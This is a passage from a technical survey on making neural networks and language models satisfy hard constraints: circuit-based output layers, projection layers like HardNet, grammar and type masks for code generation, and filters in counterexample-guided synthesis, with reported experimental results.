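$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{q(y\mid x)\,c(x,y)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}q(y\mid x)\,c(x,y).$$

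With 24 labels, the sum for $Z$ has nearly 17 million terms, so the layer needs a quicker way to add them up. It first compiles the formula into a *circuit*, a network of additions and multiplications that reuses partial results. For "exactly one of $n$ labels is true", let $N_k$ be the probability that none of the first $k$ labels is true and $E_k$ the probability that exactly one is. Then

$$N_k=N_{k-1}(1-p_k),\qquad E_k=E_{k-1}(1-p_k)+N_{k-1}\,p_k .$$

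With label probabilities 0.8 and 0.3, the first label gives $N_1=0.2$ and $E_1=0.8$, and the second gives $E_2=0.8\times 0.7+0.2\times 0.3=0.62$. This method takes three multiplications per label, while listing every allowed output separately takes about $n^2$ multiplications in total.

Multiplication here stands for "and" and addition for "or", which is correct only under two conditions. The alternatives in an addition must exclude each other, or the circuit would count some outputs twice. The parts of a multiplication must share no labels, because otherwise the probability of the conjunction is not the product of its parts' probabilities. A compiler has to rewrite the formula until both conditions hold, which is the computationally demanding step.

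To draw an output, the layer works back through the circuit from the last addition. At each addition it reaches, it picks a branch with probability proportional to that branch's value. At the last addition, it picks the branch with value 0.56 with probability 0.90 and the branch with value 0.06 with probability 0.10. Every route through the circuit ends in an allowed output.

Independent label probabilities don't capture how labels depend on each other. If two routes around a lake are equally good, each step on either route gets a middling probability, and the probabilities don't show which steps belong together. Ahmed and colleagues therefore let $q$ be a mixture of several sets of label probabilities, or let the network set the weights of the branches in the formula's circuit. Finding the most probable output can then require an approximation, which still gives an output that satisfies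 the formula but may miss a more probable one.

They compared the layer with ordinary training and with semantic loss on three tasks. The tasks were finding the shortest path in a 4-by-4 grid with some connections missing, predicting how a person ranks four kinds of sushi, and finding the route with the lowest total weight across a 12-by-12 map from the game Warcraft II. In the table, "valid" is the percentage of outputs that satisfy the formula, and "correct" is the percentage that match the right answer completely.

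| Task | Ordinary: valid, correct | Semantic loss: valid, correct | Layer: valid, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid path | 7.0, 5.6 | 75.2, 28.5 | 100, 37.6 |
| Sushi ranking | 2.7, 1.0 | 69.8, 15.0 | 100, 20.8 |
| Warcraft route | 56.9, 55.0 | 61.2, 59.4 | 100, 78.2 |

Xu and colleagues themselves had reported 69.9% valid grid paths with semantic loss. In the grid task, the ordinary network got 86% of the individual labels right, but its labels rarely formed a path together. On the Warcraft maps, the layer reduced the share of correct individual labels from 97.7% to 96.3%. A valid route that differs from the correct route can have more wrong squares than a broken copy of the correct route, but a unit in the game could follow the valid one.

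### Choosing one of several alternatives

*MultiplexNet* (Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues, 2021) represents formulas about real numbers in *disjunctive normal form*, as alternatives joined by "or", each a set of linear inequalities joined by "and". The output layer has one transformation for each alternative, built so that its result always satisfies that alternative.

For "$x\ge 2$ or $x\le -2$" and a raw output $\tilde{x}$, the two transformations can be

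$$h_1=\text{ReLU}(\tilde{x})+2,\qquad h_2=-\text{ReLU}(-\tilde{x})-2 .$$

One transformation turns a raw output of 0.5 into 2.5, and the other turns it into −2. The model also learns probabilities for choosing between them. A poor choice may give an inaccurate answer, but either answer satisfies the formula.

Hoernle and colleagues tested this on photographs from 100 classes in 20 groups, such as trees, which include maples and oaks. The rule required the network to put nearly all its probability on a single group. An ordinary network satisfied it on 83.8% of images, a network trained with DL2's penalty on 85.8%, and MultiplexNet on all of them. MultiplexNet predicted the right group slightly more often than the ordinary network (85.4% against 84.0%) but the right class slightly less often (74.4% against 75.0%).

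The list of alternatives can become very long. The formula "($a_1$ or $b_1$) and ($a_2$ or $b_2$) and …" with 20 brackets has $2^{20}$ alternatives, about a million, because each alternative takes one member from each bracket. Hoernle and colleagues acknowledge that the growth can be exponential, and Ahmed and colleagues estimate that their own path-finding tasks would need trillions of alternatives. If the brackets have no variables in common, a circuit handles all 20 easily by computing each bracket as "$a_i$, or else $b_i$ without $a_i$" and multiplying the results.

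### Moving the output into the permitted region

If a raw output breaks a linear rule, a layer can move it to a nearby point that obeys the rule. For a single rule $a\cdot y\le b$, the nearest such point has a simple formula:

$$y' = y-\frac{a}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\,\text{ReLU}(a\cdot y-b).$$

In Min and Azizan's example, the output is $(3,5)$, but its first number must be at least as large as its second. The rule is $-y_1+y_2\le 0$, so $a=(-1,1)$ and $b=0$. The violation and $\lVert a\rVert^2$ are both 2, so the layer subtracts $(-1,1)$ once and outputs $(4,4)$.

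HardNet extends this to several rules at once, with lower and upper limits $l\le Ay\le u$ that may depend on the network's input:

$$y'=y+A^{+}\bigl[\text{ReLU}(l-Ay)-\text{ReLU}(Ay-u)\bigr].$$

Here $A^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $A$, which converts the required changes in $Ay$ into a change in $y$. The formula changes only the quantities that are out of range. This avoids the problem in the previous section, where correcting the weights (−1, 1) to meet either requirement broke the other. For those two requirements, the formula gives (0, −1) in one step.

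This works only if each input has at least one output that satisfies all the rules and the rows of $A$ are linearly independent, so there can be no more rows than outputs. With two outputs and three rows, changing one quantity generally changes another. Min and Azizan also prove that if a family of networks can approximate every target function, adding the layer still lets it approximate every target function that obeys the rules.

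In one experiment, a network steered a simulated vehicle past two obstacles, with safety rules stricter than merely not hitting them.

| Controller | Average cost | Worst violation | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 422 | 158 | 256 min |
| Network with penalty | 480 | 6.9 | 255 min |
| HardNet | 519 | 0 | 370 min |
| Conventional safe controller | 948 | 0 | none |

HardNet obeyed the rules exactly. Its control cost was about 8% higher than the cost of nearly obeying them, but still little more than half that of the conventional controller.

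HardNet's formula can't handle constraints containing "or", which may split the permitted region into separate pieces. *Beyond the Convexity Assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) presents a layer that can. With one output, the permitted values form a set of intervals, and the layer moves a forbidden value to the nearest endpoint. With several outputs, the layer corrects them in order, which is harder because an early choice may leave no permitted value for a later one.

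They illustrate the method with rules for a value $x_5$. It must be at least $x_1$ and at most $x_4$, and it must also be at most $x_2$ or at least $x_3$. Suppose the first four values are 5, 4, 7 and 6. Then $x_5$ must lie between 5 and 6 and also be at most 4 or at least 7, which is impossible. To prevent this, the compiler first works out which values of $x_1$ to $x_4$ leave room for $x_5$. It combines each lower limit on $x_5$ with each upper limit and obtains

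$$x_1\le x_4 \quad\text{and}\quad (x_1\le x_2 \ \text{ or }\ x_3\le x_4).$$

The layer applies these derived rules first. They raise $x_4$ from 6 to 7, and $x_5$ must then be 7. If the derived rules contradict each other after the compiler has eliminated every variable, no output can satisfy the original rules. The compiler reports this, just as a symbolic generator would return "unsat".

Stoian and Giunchiglia added the layer to five models that generate artificial records, such as house sales in which certain postcodes imply a minimum price. In 13 of 25 combinations of model and dataset, more than half the records generated without the layer broke a rule, and in five of them every record did. No records generated with the layer broke a rule. To judge quality, they trained classifiers on the artificial records and tested them on real ones. The layer improved the classifiers' F1, a standard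 measure of accuracy, in 19 of 20 comparisons. Generating 1,000 records took up to 0.22 seconds on average with the layer and up to 0.15 seconds without it.

The comparisons on paths, rankings and records suggest that hard constraints have a practical advantage over soft ones for rules that an ordinary network often breaks. If the correct answers also obey the rule, removing forbidden outputs leaves more probability for the correct one. Fischer and colleagues cite an earlier study, by Márquez-Neila and others in 2017, that found no practical advantage.

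The methods differ in the rules they accept and in what limits them.

| Method | Rules it can express | Main limit | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic loss | any formula over true-or-false labels | size of the circuit | discouraged |
| DL2 | "and", "or" and "not" over comparisons of numbers | losses with many terms are hard to minimise | discouraged |
| Ahmed and colleagues | any formula over true-or-false labels | size of the circuit | impossible |
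| MultiplexNet | "and", "or" and "not" over linear inequalities | number of alternatives | impossible |
| HardNet | linear limits joined by "and" | no more rows than outputs | impossible |
| Stoian and Giunchiglia | "and", "or" and "not" over linear inequalities | number of derived rules | impossible |

The survey *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (2022) also describes NESTER, which passes the network's outputs to a separate constraint program that can enforce rules on both categories and numbers.

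These layers make violations impossible only in exact arithmetic. Several of them put a corrected output exactly on the constraint boundary, where a rounding error could push it across, so an engineer may want to add a small margin.

### Rebuilding the layer in every round

In a CEGIS loop, the candidate is the network's output and the store of counterexamples supplies the formula. For the intervals within 0 to 15, let $a$ and $b$ be the lower and upper ends. The counterexample "2 belongs outside" becomes "$a\ge 3$ or $b\le 1$", and "12 belongs outside" becomes "$a\ge 13$ or $b\le 11$". A number $n$ that belongs inside gives two limits, $a\le n$ and $b\ge n$. The layer of Stoian and Giunchiglia accepts all of these rules.

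If the network ignores its store and proposes 0–15 again, the layer corrects it. When it fixes the left end first, it keeps 0 and lowers the right end to 1. When it fixes the right end first, it keeps 15 and raises the left end to 13. Both 0–1 and 13–15 respect the two counterexamples, and neither is close to the target, 3–9. (The raw ends may be fractions, but rounding them afterwards is safe because every limit is a whole number.)

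The layer gives the loop full consistency without any proof about the network. Stoian and Giunchiglia prove that the corrected output satisfies the rules for every raw output, provided the rules can be satisfied. Bad weights can therefore produce bad candidates but not inconsistent ones. The earlier bounds on the number of rounds apply again. If no interval fits the store, the compiler reports this.

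Each counterexample adds a conjunct to the formula, so the engineer has to rebuild the layer in every round. In the experiments on hard constraints above, the rules were known before training began, and Stoian and Giunchiglia compile them only once. Attaching the new layer to the old weights preserves the guarantee, but the network wasn't trained with that layer, so the gains in accuracy may not carry over. Retraining in every round might recover them, but it would take much more computation.

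Adding a conjunct takes HardNet little extra computation, because it only adds a row to the matrix. However, HardNet's formula no longer applies once the matrix has more rows than the network has outputs. Min and Azizan suggest a general convex optimiser for such cases, but it is slower and still can't handle constraints joined by "or".

For the other layers, the formula can become too large for a computer to handle. Combining 10 lower limits with 10 upper limits on one variable gives 100 derived rules. If half of those are lower limits on the next variable and half are upper limits, eliminating that variable gives 2,500. Stoian and Giunchiglia acknowledge that the number of rules may grow faster than any polynomial. The interval problem avoids this growth because it has only two variables. Circuits can also grow exponentially. Some growth seems unavoidable, because it is easy to check whether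 a formula has a solution once it has been compiled into a circuit, so a compiler that was fast on every formula would solve every SAT problem quickly.

### How large the circuits get in practice

Defenders of these layers reply that many rules people want compile to small circuits. Xu and colleagues point out that compilation is efficient for formulas of bounded *treewidth*, which roughly means that a compiler can process the formula while tracking only a few variables at a time. For example, the rule that every cat and every dog is an animal needs a circuit with two branches. If "animal" is true, "cat" and "dog" can each be true or false, and if "animal" is false, both are false. Repeating this down a tree of categories gives a circuit whose size grows roughly in proportion to the number of categories.

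The experiments support this reply for rules of that kind. Ahmed and colleagues compiled the rules for 12 classification tasks with between 56 and 4,130 categories. Their layer predicted the complete set of correct labels more often than the best earlier method on 11 tasks and about as often on the other. The earlier method's outputs also always satisfied the rules, so the improvement came from better probabilities among the allowed outputs.

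Circuit size depends less on the number of labels than on how the rule connects them. The Warcraft map has only 144 squares, but the circuit for valid routes had a size of about $10^{10}$. Whether a square can be on the route depends on how all the others connect, so the compiler has to track far more information at once.

A counterexample in program synthesis is often closer to the second case. Its conjunct describes a whole run of the unfinished program on one input, including every shift and comparison that affects the result. Compiling the circuit is also harder than solving the constraints in a symbolic generator, because the solver needs to find only one candidate that fits the store, whereas the circuit has to represent all of them so that the network can select one.

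Finding one candidate that fits the counterexamples can be far easier than building a circuit for all the candidates that fit. Suppose a candidate joins conditions from a fixed list with "and", as in Saha's account of Sorcar. If the candidate must accept a counterexample, it can't include any condition that the counterexample fails. If it must reject the counterexample, it must include at least one such condition. A symbolic generator can include every condition that hasn't been ruled out, and the result will fit if any candidate does. But a circuit for all the candidates that fit would make it easy to count them, and counting the solutions of formulas like these is a standard problem with no known fast method.

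A long store can also make the circuit smaller again, because fewer candidates remain. In the sketch for the rightmost 0, five inputs left only one pair of constants. A circuit for one pair is tiny, but it gives that pair a probability of 1 whatever the network computes, so the compiler has already solved the synthesis problem without using the network.

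## Constraining a language model's output token by token

The layers in the previous section need an output of fixed size, but a language model writes its candidate one token at a time, and the candidate's length isn't known in advance. However, the engineer can change the probabilities for each token before the system draws it.

### Why ordinary sampling excludes nothing

A model's probability for a whole string is the product of its probabilities for the tokens:

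$$p(t_1t_2\dots t_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(t_i\mid t_1\dots t_{i-1}).$$

Softmax makes every factor positive, so every string has a positive probability, including one that the verifier has just refuted. That probability can be negligible. With 50 tokens and no score more than 20 below the highest, a token's probability can be as low as $4\times10^{-11}$. But nothing forces a wrong token's probability to be that low, so after the verifier refutes 0–15, the model may still give 0–15 the highest probability.

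In practice, some probabilities do become zero. *Top-k sampling* keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, and *top-p sampling* keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Rounding can also do this. In 32-bit arithmetic, a token whose score is more than about 104 below the highest gets a probability of exactly zero. But all three remove unlikely tokens whether or not they are wrong, so they can remove the only correct continuation and keep the refuted one.

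### Masks and grammars

A mask removes tokens that a rule forbids. The decoder, the program that picks the tokens, sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero and rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1. The layer built by Ahmed and colleagues does the same to whole outputs.

A common rule is that the text must follow a grammar. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) uses an incremental parser, which reads the unfinished text and returns every token that can come next. The decoder removes all other tokens, picks one of those left and passes it to the parser, which works out the next set. The parser allows the end-of-text marker only when the text is complete.

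For the intervals within 0 to 15, the grammar is a number, a dash and another number. Suppose each token is a single character. At the start, only digits are allowed. After "3", only the dash is allowed, because a second digit would make the number greater than 15. After "1", the dash and the digits 0 to 5 are allowed.

Checking a whole vocabulary at every step can be slow. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) works out in advance what each token requires of the parser's stack, its record of unfinished constructions. A single pass through the stack then identifies all the allowed tokens, and the model writes almost as fast as it would without a mask. The preparation must be repeated for each new grammar or vocabulary.

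A grammar meant for code can also permit English prose. In *ChopChop*, Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked CodeLlama-7B to rewrite a program in a small functional language, using a mask to block tokens that the language's grammar didn't allow. In one case, the model began with "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program". The mask allowed this because a row of words parses as a series of function calls in that grammar.

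### Rules about meaning

Most compilation errors in generated code come from breaking rules that a grammar can't express. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) found that on average only 6% of the compilation errors in TypeScript programs written by six models were syntax errors. The other 94% were type errors, such as passing a number to a function that takes text.

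A standard type checker works on finished programs, but a mask must handle unfinished ones. Suppose an unfinished program ends in `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number and `parseInt` expects a string. The argument has the wrong type, but the model can still correct it by continuing the expression. Mündler and colleagues' system looks for such a correction by searching a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations. From "number", the operation `.toString` leads to a function that returns a string, and calling that function leads to "string". The system therefore accepts a continuation that starts with `.toString()` and rejects a comma, which would leave the argument as a number.

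Running this search for every token in the vocabulary took more than the five minutes allowed on every problem tried. The decoder instead draws a token first and then tests it. If the token fails, the decoder sets its probability to zero and draws again. This gives exactly the same probabilities as a full mask and usually requires only one test. With the smallest model, the first token drawn passed 99.4% of the time.

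ChopChop lets its user write other rules of this kind. In one of Nagy and colleagues' examples, the model must write a sum of odd numbers whose total is even, and it has written "1+2" so far. The next token can't be "+", since the sum would then contain the even number 2. It can be another 2, because the text could still become "1+221", whose two odd numbers add up to 222.

To find this out, ChopChop first lists the ways to read the unfinished text, with the 2 as either a complete number or the start of a longer one. It then builds a finite graph with loops that represents the infinitely many programs that could follow. User-supplied functions remove programs that contain even numbers or have odd totals, and ChopChop allows the token if any programs remain. Nagy and colleagues also used the system to enforce types and to make a model write programs equivalent to a given one.

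Later systems enforce constraints closer to the specifications used in synthesis. *Projectional Decoding* (2026) tests each token against conditions that the finished program must satisfy, such as a condition on its result. *AGDecode* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) translates safety rules for C programs into logical constraints and passes them to a solver. For instance, a program must make sure that the array `arr` points to something before reading one of its elements.

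### The test that a counterexample mask needs

In a CEGIS loop, the rule is that the candidate must behave correctly on every stored counterexample. Let $w$ be the text so far, $t$ the proposed token and $E$ the store, and let $wtv$ be the candidate that results if the model continues with $v$. The mask should allow $t$ exactly when

$$\text{there is some } v \text{ such that } \varphi(wtv,x)\ \text{ for every } x\in E .$$

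Suppose each number is one token, and the store records that 5 belongs inside the interval and that 2, 10 and 12 belong outside. An interval that contains 5 but not 2 must start at 3, 4 or 5, so the mask allows only these lower bounds. An interval that contains 5 but not 10 must end at a number from 5 to 9, so it also excludes 12. Three lower bounds and five upper bounds give 15 intervals, and the model can write any of these but no others.

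In this store, the allowed upper bounds don't depend on the lower bound, but in general they do. If a store contains only "2 belongs outside" and "12 belongs outside", a model that chooses 0 as the lower bound must choose 0 or 1 as the upper bound, while one that chooses 3 can choose any upper bound from 3 to 11.

For a finite class of programs, a SAT solver can perform the test. It takes the formula for the whole store, as in sketching, and adds the requirement that the program begin with $wt$. If the combined formula is satisfiable, the solver also returns a complete program that fits the store. The loop then has a consistent candidate, and the model's role is to produce a better one. Testing tokens this way takes more solver calls than a symbolic generator, which needs one per round. But if the model's next token matches the next token of the program the solver has just returned, the decoder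 can accept it without another call.

An exact test gives full consistency, just as rebuilding the output layer in every round does. If the empty text fails the test, no candidate is consistent with the stored counterexamples.

The guarantee covers only finished candidates. A model that may write sums of any length could produce "1+1+1+…" forever, and every prefix would pass the test because a suitable ending always exists. Requiring an ending that fits within the remaining tokens prevents this.

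### Dead ends and lost solutions

For general programs, nobody can build an exact test of whether a partial program can be completed to satisfy the store. Suppose the store requires the output 1, and the model has written all of a program except one number, $n$. The program runs some computation $M$ for $n$ steps, then outputs 1 if $M$ has finished and 0 otherwise. Any completed version is easy to check because it always stops. But a suitable $n$ exists only if $M$ eventually finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every $M$. Nagy and colleagues point out that the test can be undecidable even when any single finished program can be checked.

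A limit on length makes the number of endings finite, but there may be far too many to try. Practical systems therefore approximate the test, so they can wrongly accept or wrongly reject a partial output.

An *over-approximation* accepts every prefix that has a suitable ending, along with some that have none. Checking each counterexample separately is one way to get it. In the interval problem, this would allow the lower bound 0, because some intervals that start at 0 contain 5 and others leave out 2. No interval that starts at 0 does both, so the mask would then forbid every upper bound and the decoder would have to go back.

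An *under-approximation* accepts only prefixes that have a suitable ending, but rejects some that do. Suppose the test tries only the shortest interval for each lower bound. It accepts 5, because 5–5 fits the store, but it rejects 3 and 4, because 3–3 and 4–4 don't contain 5. If the target is 3–9, the model can't write it.

An over-approximation slows decoding, but it excludes no consistent candidate, and the decoder can reject any inconsistent one by checking it before returning it. Nagy and colleagues prove that, with such a check, the masked model produces every valid program at least as often as the unmasked model does under top-k or top-p sampling. An under-approximation is worse for the loop because it may exclude the only correct candidate, so exhausting the search doesn't prove that no correct candidate exists.

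The same choice arises whenever a solver runs out of time. Maghera and colleagues' system can forbid an undecided token, which may lose solutions, or allow it, since a later test may decide. They allowed undecided tokens on 77 programming tasks in C, with a limit of five seconds per test. Between 22% and 25% of the tests ran out of time.

The length of the program had little effect on the solver's running time. The solver is slow after `arr[i` because it has to consider every expression that starts with the letter i, including those that use other variables whose names start with i. Once the model completes the statement, the solver has only one expression to consider and is quick again. Maghera and colleagues suggest testing at the end of each statement.

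They also ran into dead ends. If the model has written `*` and then proposes the name of a pointer it hasn't checked, the decoder can reject the name, but the `*` must still be followed by a pointer that is safe to use, and there may not be one. Their system could not go back further, which they describe as a severe limitation.

*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) shows how a mask can rule out valid programs. The type system built by Mündler and colleagues covers only part of TypeScript, and it doesn't allow a program to call a function that is defined further down. Biagiola and colleagues found that it rejected 982 of 4,231 programs that the small model Gemma 2 2B had written without a mask and that the official compiler had accepted.

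One of these programs counts palindromes. It calls `isPalindrome` before defining that function at the end. With the mask on, the model wrote `is`, but the mask blocked the rest of the name, so the model completed it as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether something is not a number. The program compiled but gave wrong answers.

### Barring only the strings already refuted

A much simpler rule, which needs no program analysis, is never to generate the same string twice. The decoder stores the probability of each refuted string and subtracts it from the probability of every prefix of that string.

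Suppose the model starts with 3 with probability 0.2 and then continues with 11 half the time, so 3–11 has probability 0.1. After the verifier refutes 3–11, the decoder sets the probability of 11 after 3 to zero. The probability of starting with 3 is now 0.1 out of the remaining 0.9, or about 11%. The other candidates keep their relative probabilities, so this *sampling without replacement* is exact.

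But it is only a blacklist, which is much weaker than consistency. It is weaker still for programs, because the same program can be written in many ways. After the verifier refutes `x+1`, the model can propose `1+x`, then `x+2-1`. If length is unlimited, there are infinitely many such rewritings, and the loop may never get past the first mistake.

### How masking distorts the model's choices

Even an exact mask changes the relative probabilities of the allowed candidates, because it keeps any token that has an allowed completion, however improbable that completion is.

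Suppose the store has 5 inside and 2, 10 and 12 outside, and the model gives the lower bound 3 a probability of 0.2, 5 a probability of 0.1, and 4 almost none. After 3, the model nearly always continues with a number above 9, so the allowed upper bounds have a total probability of 0.1. After 5, their total is 0.9.

| Lower bound | Probability | Allowed continuations | Product | Chosen under the mask | Chosen under true conditioning |
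|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 67% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 33% | 82% |

True conditioning means drawing whole intervals from the model and keeping those that fit, so the relevant probabilities are 0.02 and 0.09, not the 0.2 and 0.1 that the mask uses. *AdapTrack* (2025) states that if one valid output is twice as probable as another under the original model, it should still be twice as probable under the constraint.

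To achieve this, the decoder would need to know $A(w)$, the probability that the model ends up with a suitable candidate if it continues freely from $w$. The correct probability of the next token $t$ is

$$p(t\mid w)\,\frac{A(wt)}{A(w)} .$$

A mask only asks whether $A(wt)$ is zero.

The error can be large. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example in which the model writes five binary digits, with all 32 strings equally likely. The grammar allows 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1, so each of these 17 strings should have a probability of 1/17. Under a mask, the first digit is 0 half the time, and the remaining digits must then be zeros, so 00000 gets a probability of 1/2.

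This distortion affects how good the guesses are, and so how many rounds the loop takes, but every candidate still fits the store. A model is worth using because its probabilities carry information, and a mask loses some of it. True conditioning still isn't better for every target. If the target is 3–9, the distorted choice in the table happens to favour the right lower bound.

The simplest remedy is *rejection sampling*, which lets the model write freely and discards any output that breaks the rule. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that the accepted samples have exactly the right distribution, but that getting one can take any number of attempts. For the intervals in the table, 11% of attempts succeed, so an accepted sample takes about nine attempts on average. The success rate may become tiny as the store of counterexamples grows.

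*Grammar-aligned decoding* estimates $A(w)$ as it generates programs. Kanghee Park and colleagues introduced one such method, ASAp, in 2024. At first it behaves like a mask, because it treats every allowed prefix as certain to lead to an allowed program. Suppose it samples the lower bound 3, and only 0.1 of the probability after 3 turns out to be allowed. It then compares $0.2\times0.1$ with 0.1, which gives 3 a chance of 17%. Once it has also sampled 5 and recorded the value 0.9, the chance becomes the correct 18%. Longer programs have far more prefixes, so the estimates take much longer to become accurate. In a CEGIS loop, each new counterexample can also make the old estimates out of date.

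*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) orders these methods by how far they go back after an error. ASAp goes back to the beginning, which preserves the distribution best but is slow. A mask goes back a single token. The paper's method goes back a random distance, most often to a recent token where the model had several likely choices. This is faster than ASAp but preserves the distribution less accurately.

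*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Tan and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that uses *sequential Monte Carlo*, a method that works on many unfinished candidates at once. If 100 copies of the model run with the mask on, about 67 start with 3 and 33 with 5. The method then weights each copy by the total probability of its allowed continuations, which is 0.1 after 3 and 0.9 after 5, and draws a new set of 100 from the old one in proportion to the weights. About 18 of the new set start with 3 and 82 with 5, which are the correct proportions. The result is less accurate with only a few copies. Lew and colleagues report that the method takes about as much computation as beam search, a standard method that also keeps several unfinished texts.

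### Effects on accuracy and speed

Mündler and colleagues tested their type mask on TypeScript versions of HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. Of 3,816 programs from six models, 292 didn't compile. Removing every syntax error would have reduced this to 259, whereas the type mask reduced it to 94. Most of the remaining failures were programs that the model never finished writing. In one, the mask stopped CodeLlama from sorting a number, and the model kept adding text operations until it ran out of time.

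The share of programs that passed all their tests also rose a little. But Mündler and colleagues used the mask only when retrying programs that had failed to compile, to make up for the parts of TypeScript that their system doesn't cover. Biagiola and colleagues repeated the experiment with the mask on for every program. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed all tests. The last two columns are for a low temperature, a setting that makes the model choose mostly its most probable tokens.

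| Model | Mündler: no mask | Mündler: mask after failure | Biagiola: no mask | Biagiola: mask always on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.1 | 30.2 | 35.7 | 32.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.6 | 58.3 | 58.4 | 50.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.5 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 67.6 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.9 | 71.1 | 74.8 | 68.0 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 41.0 | 43.4 | 50.3 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 72.3 |

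The two results are compatible because a mask that excludes some solutions can fix a program that has already failed, but it also breaks programs that would have been correct without it. Biagiola and colleagues then trained two of the models to use only the part of the language that the mask accepts. For Qwen2.5 32B, the masked result rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% that the retrained model reached without a mask.

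They also tested a mask that allows every valid file, using the complete grammar of TOML, a simple format for configuration files. A second version forbids the optional space before an equals sign, which doesn't change what a file can express. The table gives the percentage of files that exactly matched the right answer.

| Model | No mask | Complete grammar | No space before "=" |
|---|---|---|---|
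| Gemma 2 2B | 31.3 | 48.1 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 40.3 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B | 62.5 | 62.5 | 1.9 |

The complete grammar helped the weakest model a great deal but did not help the strongest, because that model hardly ever made syntax errors. When the strongest model had to leave out a space that it normally wrote, nearly all its attempts ran out of time or tokens. A counterexample mask could have the same effect if it allowed only programs written in a way to which the model assigns very low probability.

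The gain can be much larger when the rule is central to the task. Nagy and colleagues had three small models rewrite ten programs in an unfamiliar language, at five temperatures each. Without a mask, 26 of the 150 results were equivalent to the original program. A grammar mask raised this to 39, and a mask for equivalence raised it to 124. The set is small and the models are old, so the exact figures matter less than the gap between the two masks.

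Masks for meaning are slower than masks for grammar. The type mask increased the median time per problem by 39% on HumanEval and by 52% on a second set of problems. ChopChop added 49 to 173 milliseconds per token for CodeLlama-13B, which takes about 81 milliseconds per token on its own. In Maghera and colleagues' experiments, a test that confirmed a token typically took one to two seconds, which is too slow to run on every token of a long program.

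The models in all these experiments write their answers directly. A *reasoning model* first writes a long chain of working, mostly in ordinary language. A mask for programs would forbid the working, so the engineer has to turn the mask on only where the answer begins. By then the model may have settled on a forbidden candidate. If it concludes that the interval is 1–12 and the mask forbids 1, it has to start its answer with a number that its working doesn't support. The experiments above can't show how often this happens or how well a model recovers.

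Reasoning models can still need a mask. Mündler and colleagues cite a test on difficult Rust problems in which 18% of the programs written by OpenAI's o1-mini and 39% of those written by DeepSeek R1 failed to compile. Both are early reasoning models, and newer ones are much better at programming.

An outside engineer may not be able to use a mask with the strongest commercial models. Masking requires the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and Mündler and colleagues report that commercial services return only the chosen tokens. Some providers apply masks on their own servers to make the output follow a given data format, but a mask for counterexamples would require the provider to run the engineer's test between tokens.

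## Checking every candidate outside the network

A *filter* is an ordinary program that runs each finished candidate on the stored counterexamples and discards any that fail, so only the rest reach the verifier. Unlike a mask, it doesn't need the model's probabilities or a test that works on unfinished text. In the interval problem, once 2 is stored as "outside", the filter discards 1–12, and the loop draws another candidate without calling the verifier.

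Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues make the general case for this arrangement in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). Their framework uses a language model to propose plans, translate them into formal notation and help people complete a specification. External critics and verifiers, never the language model, judge whether a plan is correct, so any guarantee of correctness comes from them. The name alludes to SAT modulo theories, the technique behind SMT solvers, in which one component proposes truth values and another checks whether they are consistent with a theory such as arithmetic.

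### What the filter guarantees

For a store $E$ of counterexamples, the filter passes a candidate $c$ exactly when $\varphi(c,x)$ is true for every $x\in E$. Every candidate that reaches the verifier is therefore consistent with $E$. This proof doesn't involve the network's weights, so it holds for networks of any size, for commercial models whose weights are secret, and after a provider updates its model.

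A filter also avoids several difficulties of the earlier approaches. It checks candidates only against the loop's current store, so it needs no proof about all possible stores. Running a finished program on one input is usually easy, even in languages where no algorithm can decide whether an unfinished program has a suitable ending. The filter doesn't interfere with a reasoning model's working in ordinary language. Since this is rejection sampling, the accepted candidates keep the relative probabilities the model gave them.

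The counterexamples don't have to be in the prompt, because a filter can apply all of them without lengthening it. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to generate loop invariants. Adding concrete counterexamples to its prompts did not improve the results and often made them worse, particularly with smaller models. If the counterexamples do stay in the prompt, as in the regular-expression experiments of Liu and colleagues, a filter ensures that a misreading by the model wastes only one sample.

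Lu (2026) proves in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* that filtering never rejects a correct candidate if every stored counterexample is genuine, because a correct candidate behaves correctly on every input. If two loops try the same finite list of candidates in the same order, the loop with a filter returns the same first correct candidate as the loop without one, and never makes more verifier calls.

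Lu measured how many verifier calls a filter saves on small Boolean programs with eight inputs and seven gates, where each gate can be AND, OR or XOR. That gives $3^7=2{,}187$ candidates. Without a filter, the loop needed 1,094 verifier calls on average, about half the length of the list. With a filter, it needed 10.42 on average and never more than 35. This is about what we would expect if each counterexample ruled out half the remaining candidates, since halving 2,187 eleven times leaves about one. Lu warns that the figures don't show how much total computation is saved, because the filter still has to run on every candidate it skips. The experiment used fixed lists and no neural network.

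The filter can't guarantee that any of a neural generator's candidates will pass. The opening section defined a consistent generator as one that returns a fitting candidate for every store that has one. A network with a filter never submits an inconsistent candidate, but it can fail to meet this definition because it may submit nothing even when a fitting candidate exists.

### How many samples it takes

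Suppose each sample is independent and fits the store with probability $q$. The probability that $k$ samples all fail is

$$(1-q)^k .$$

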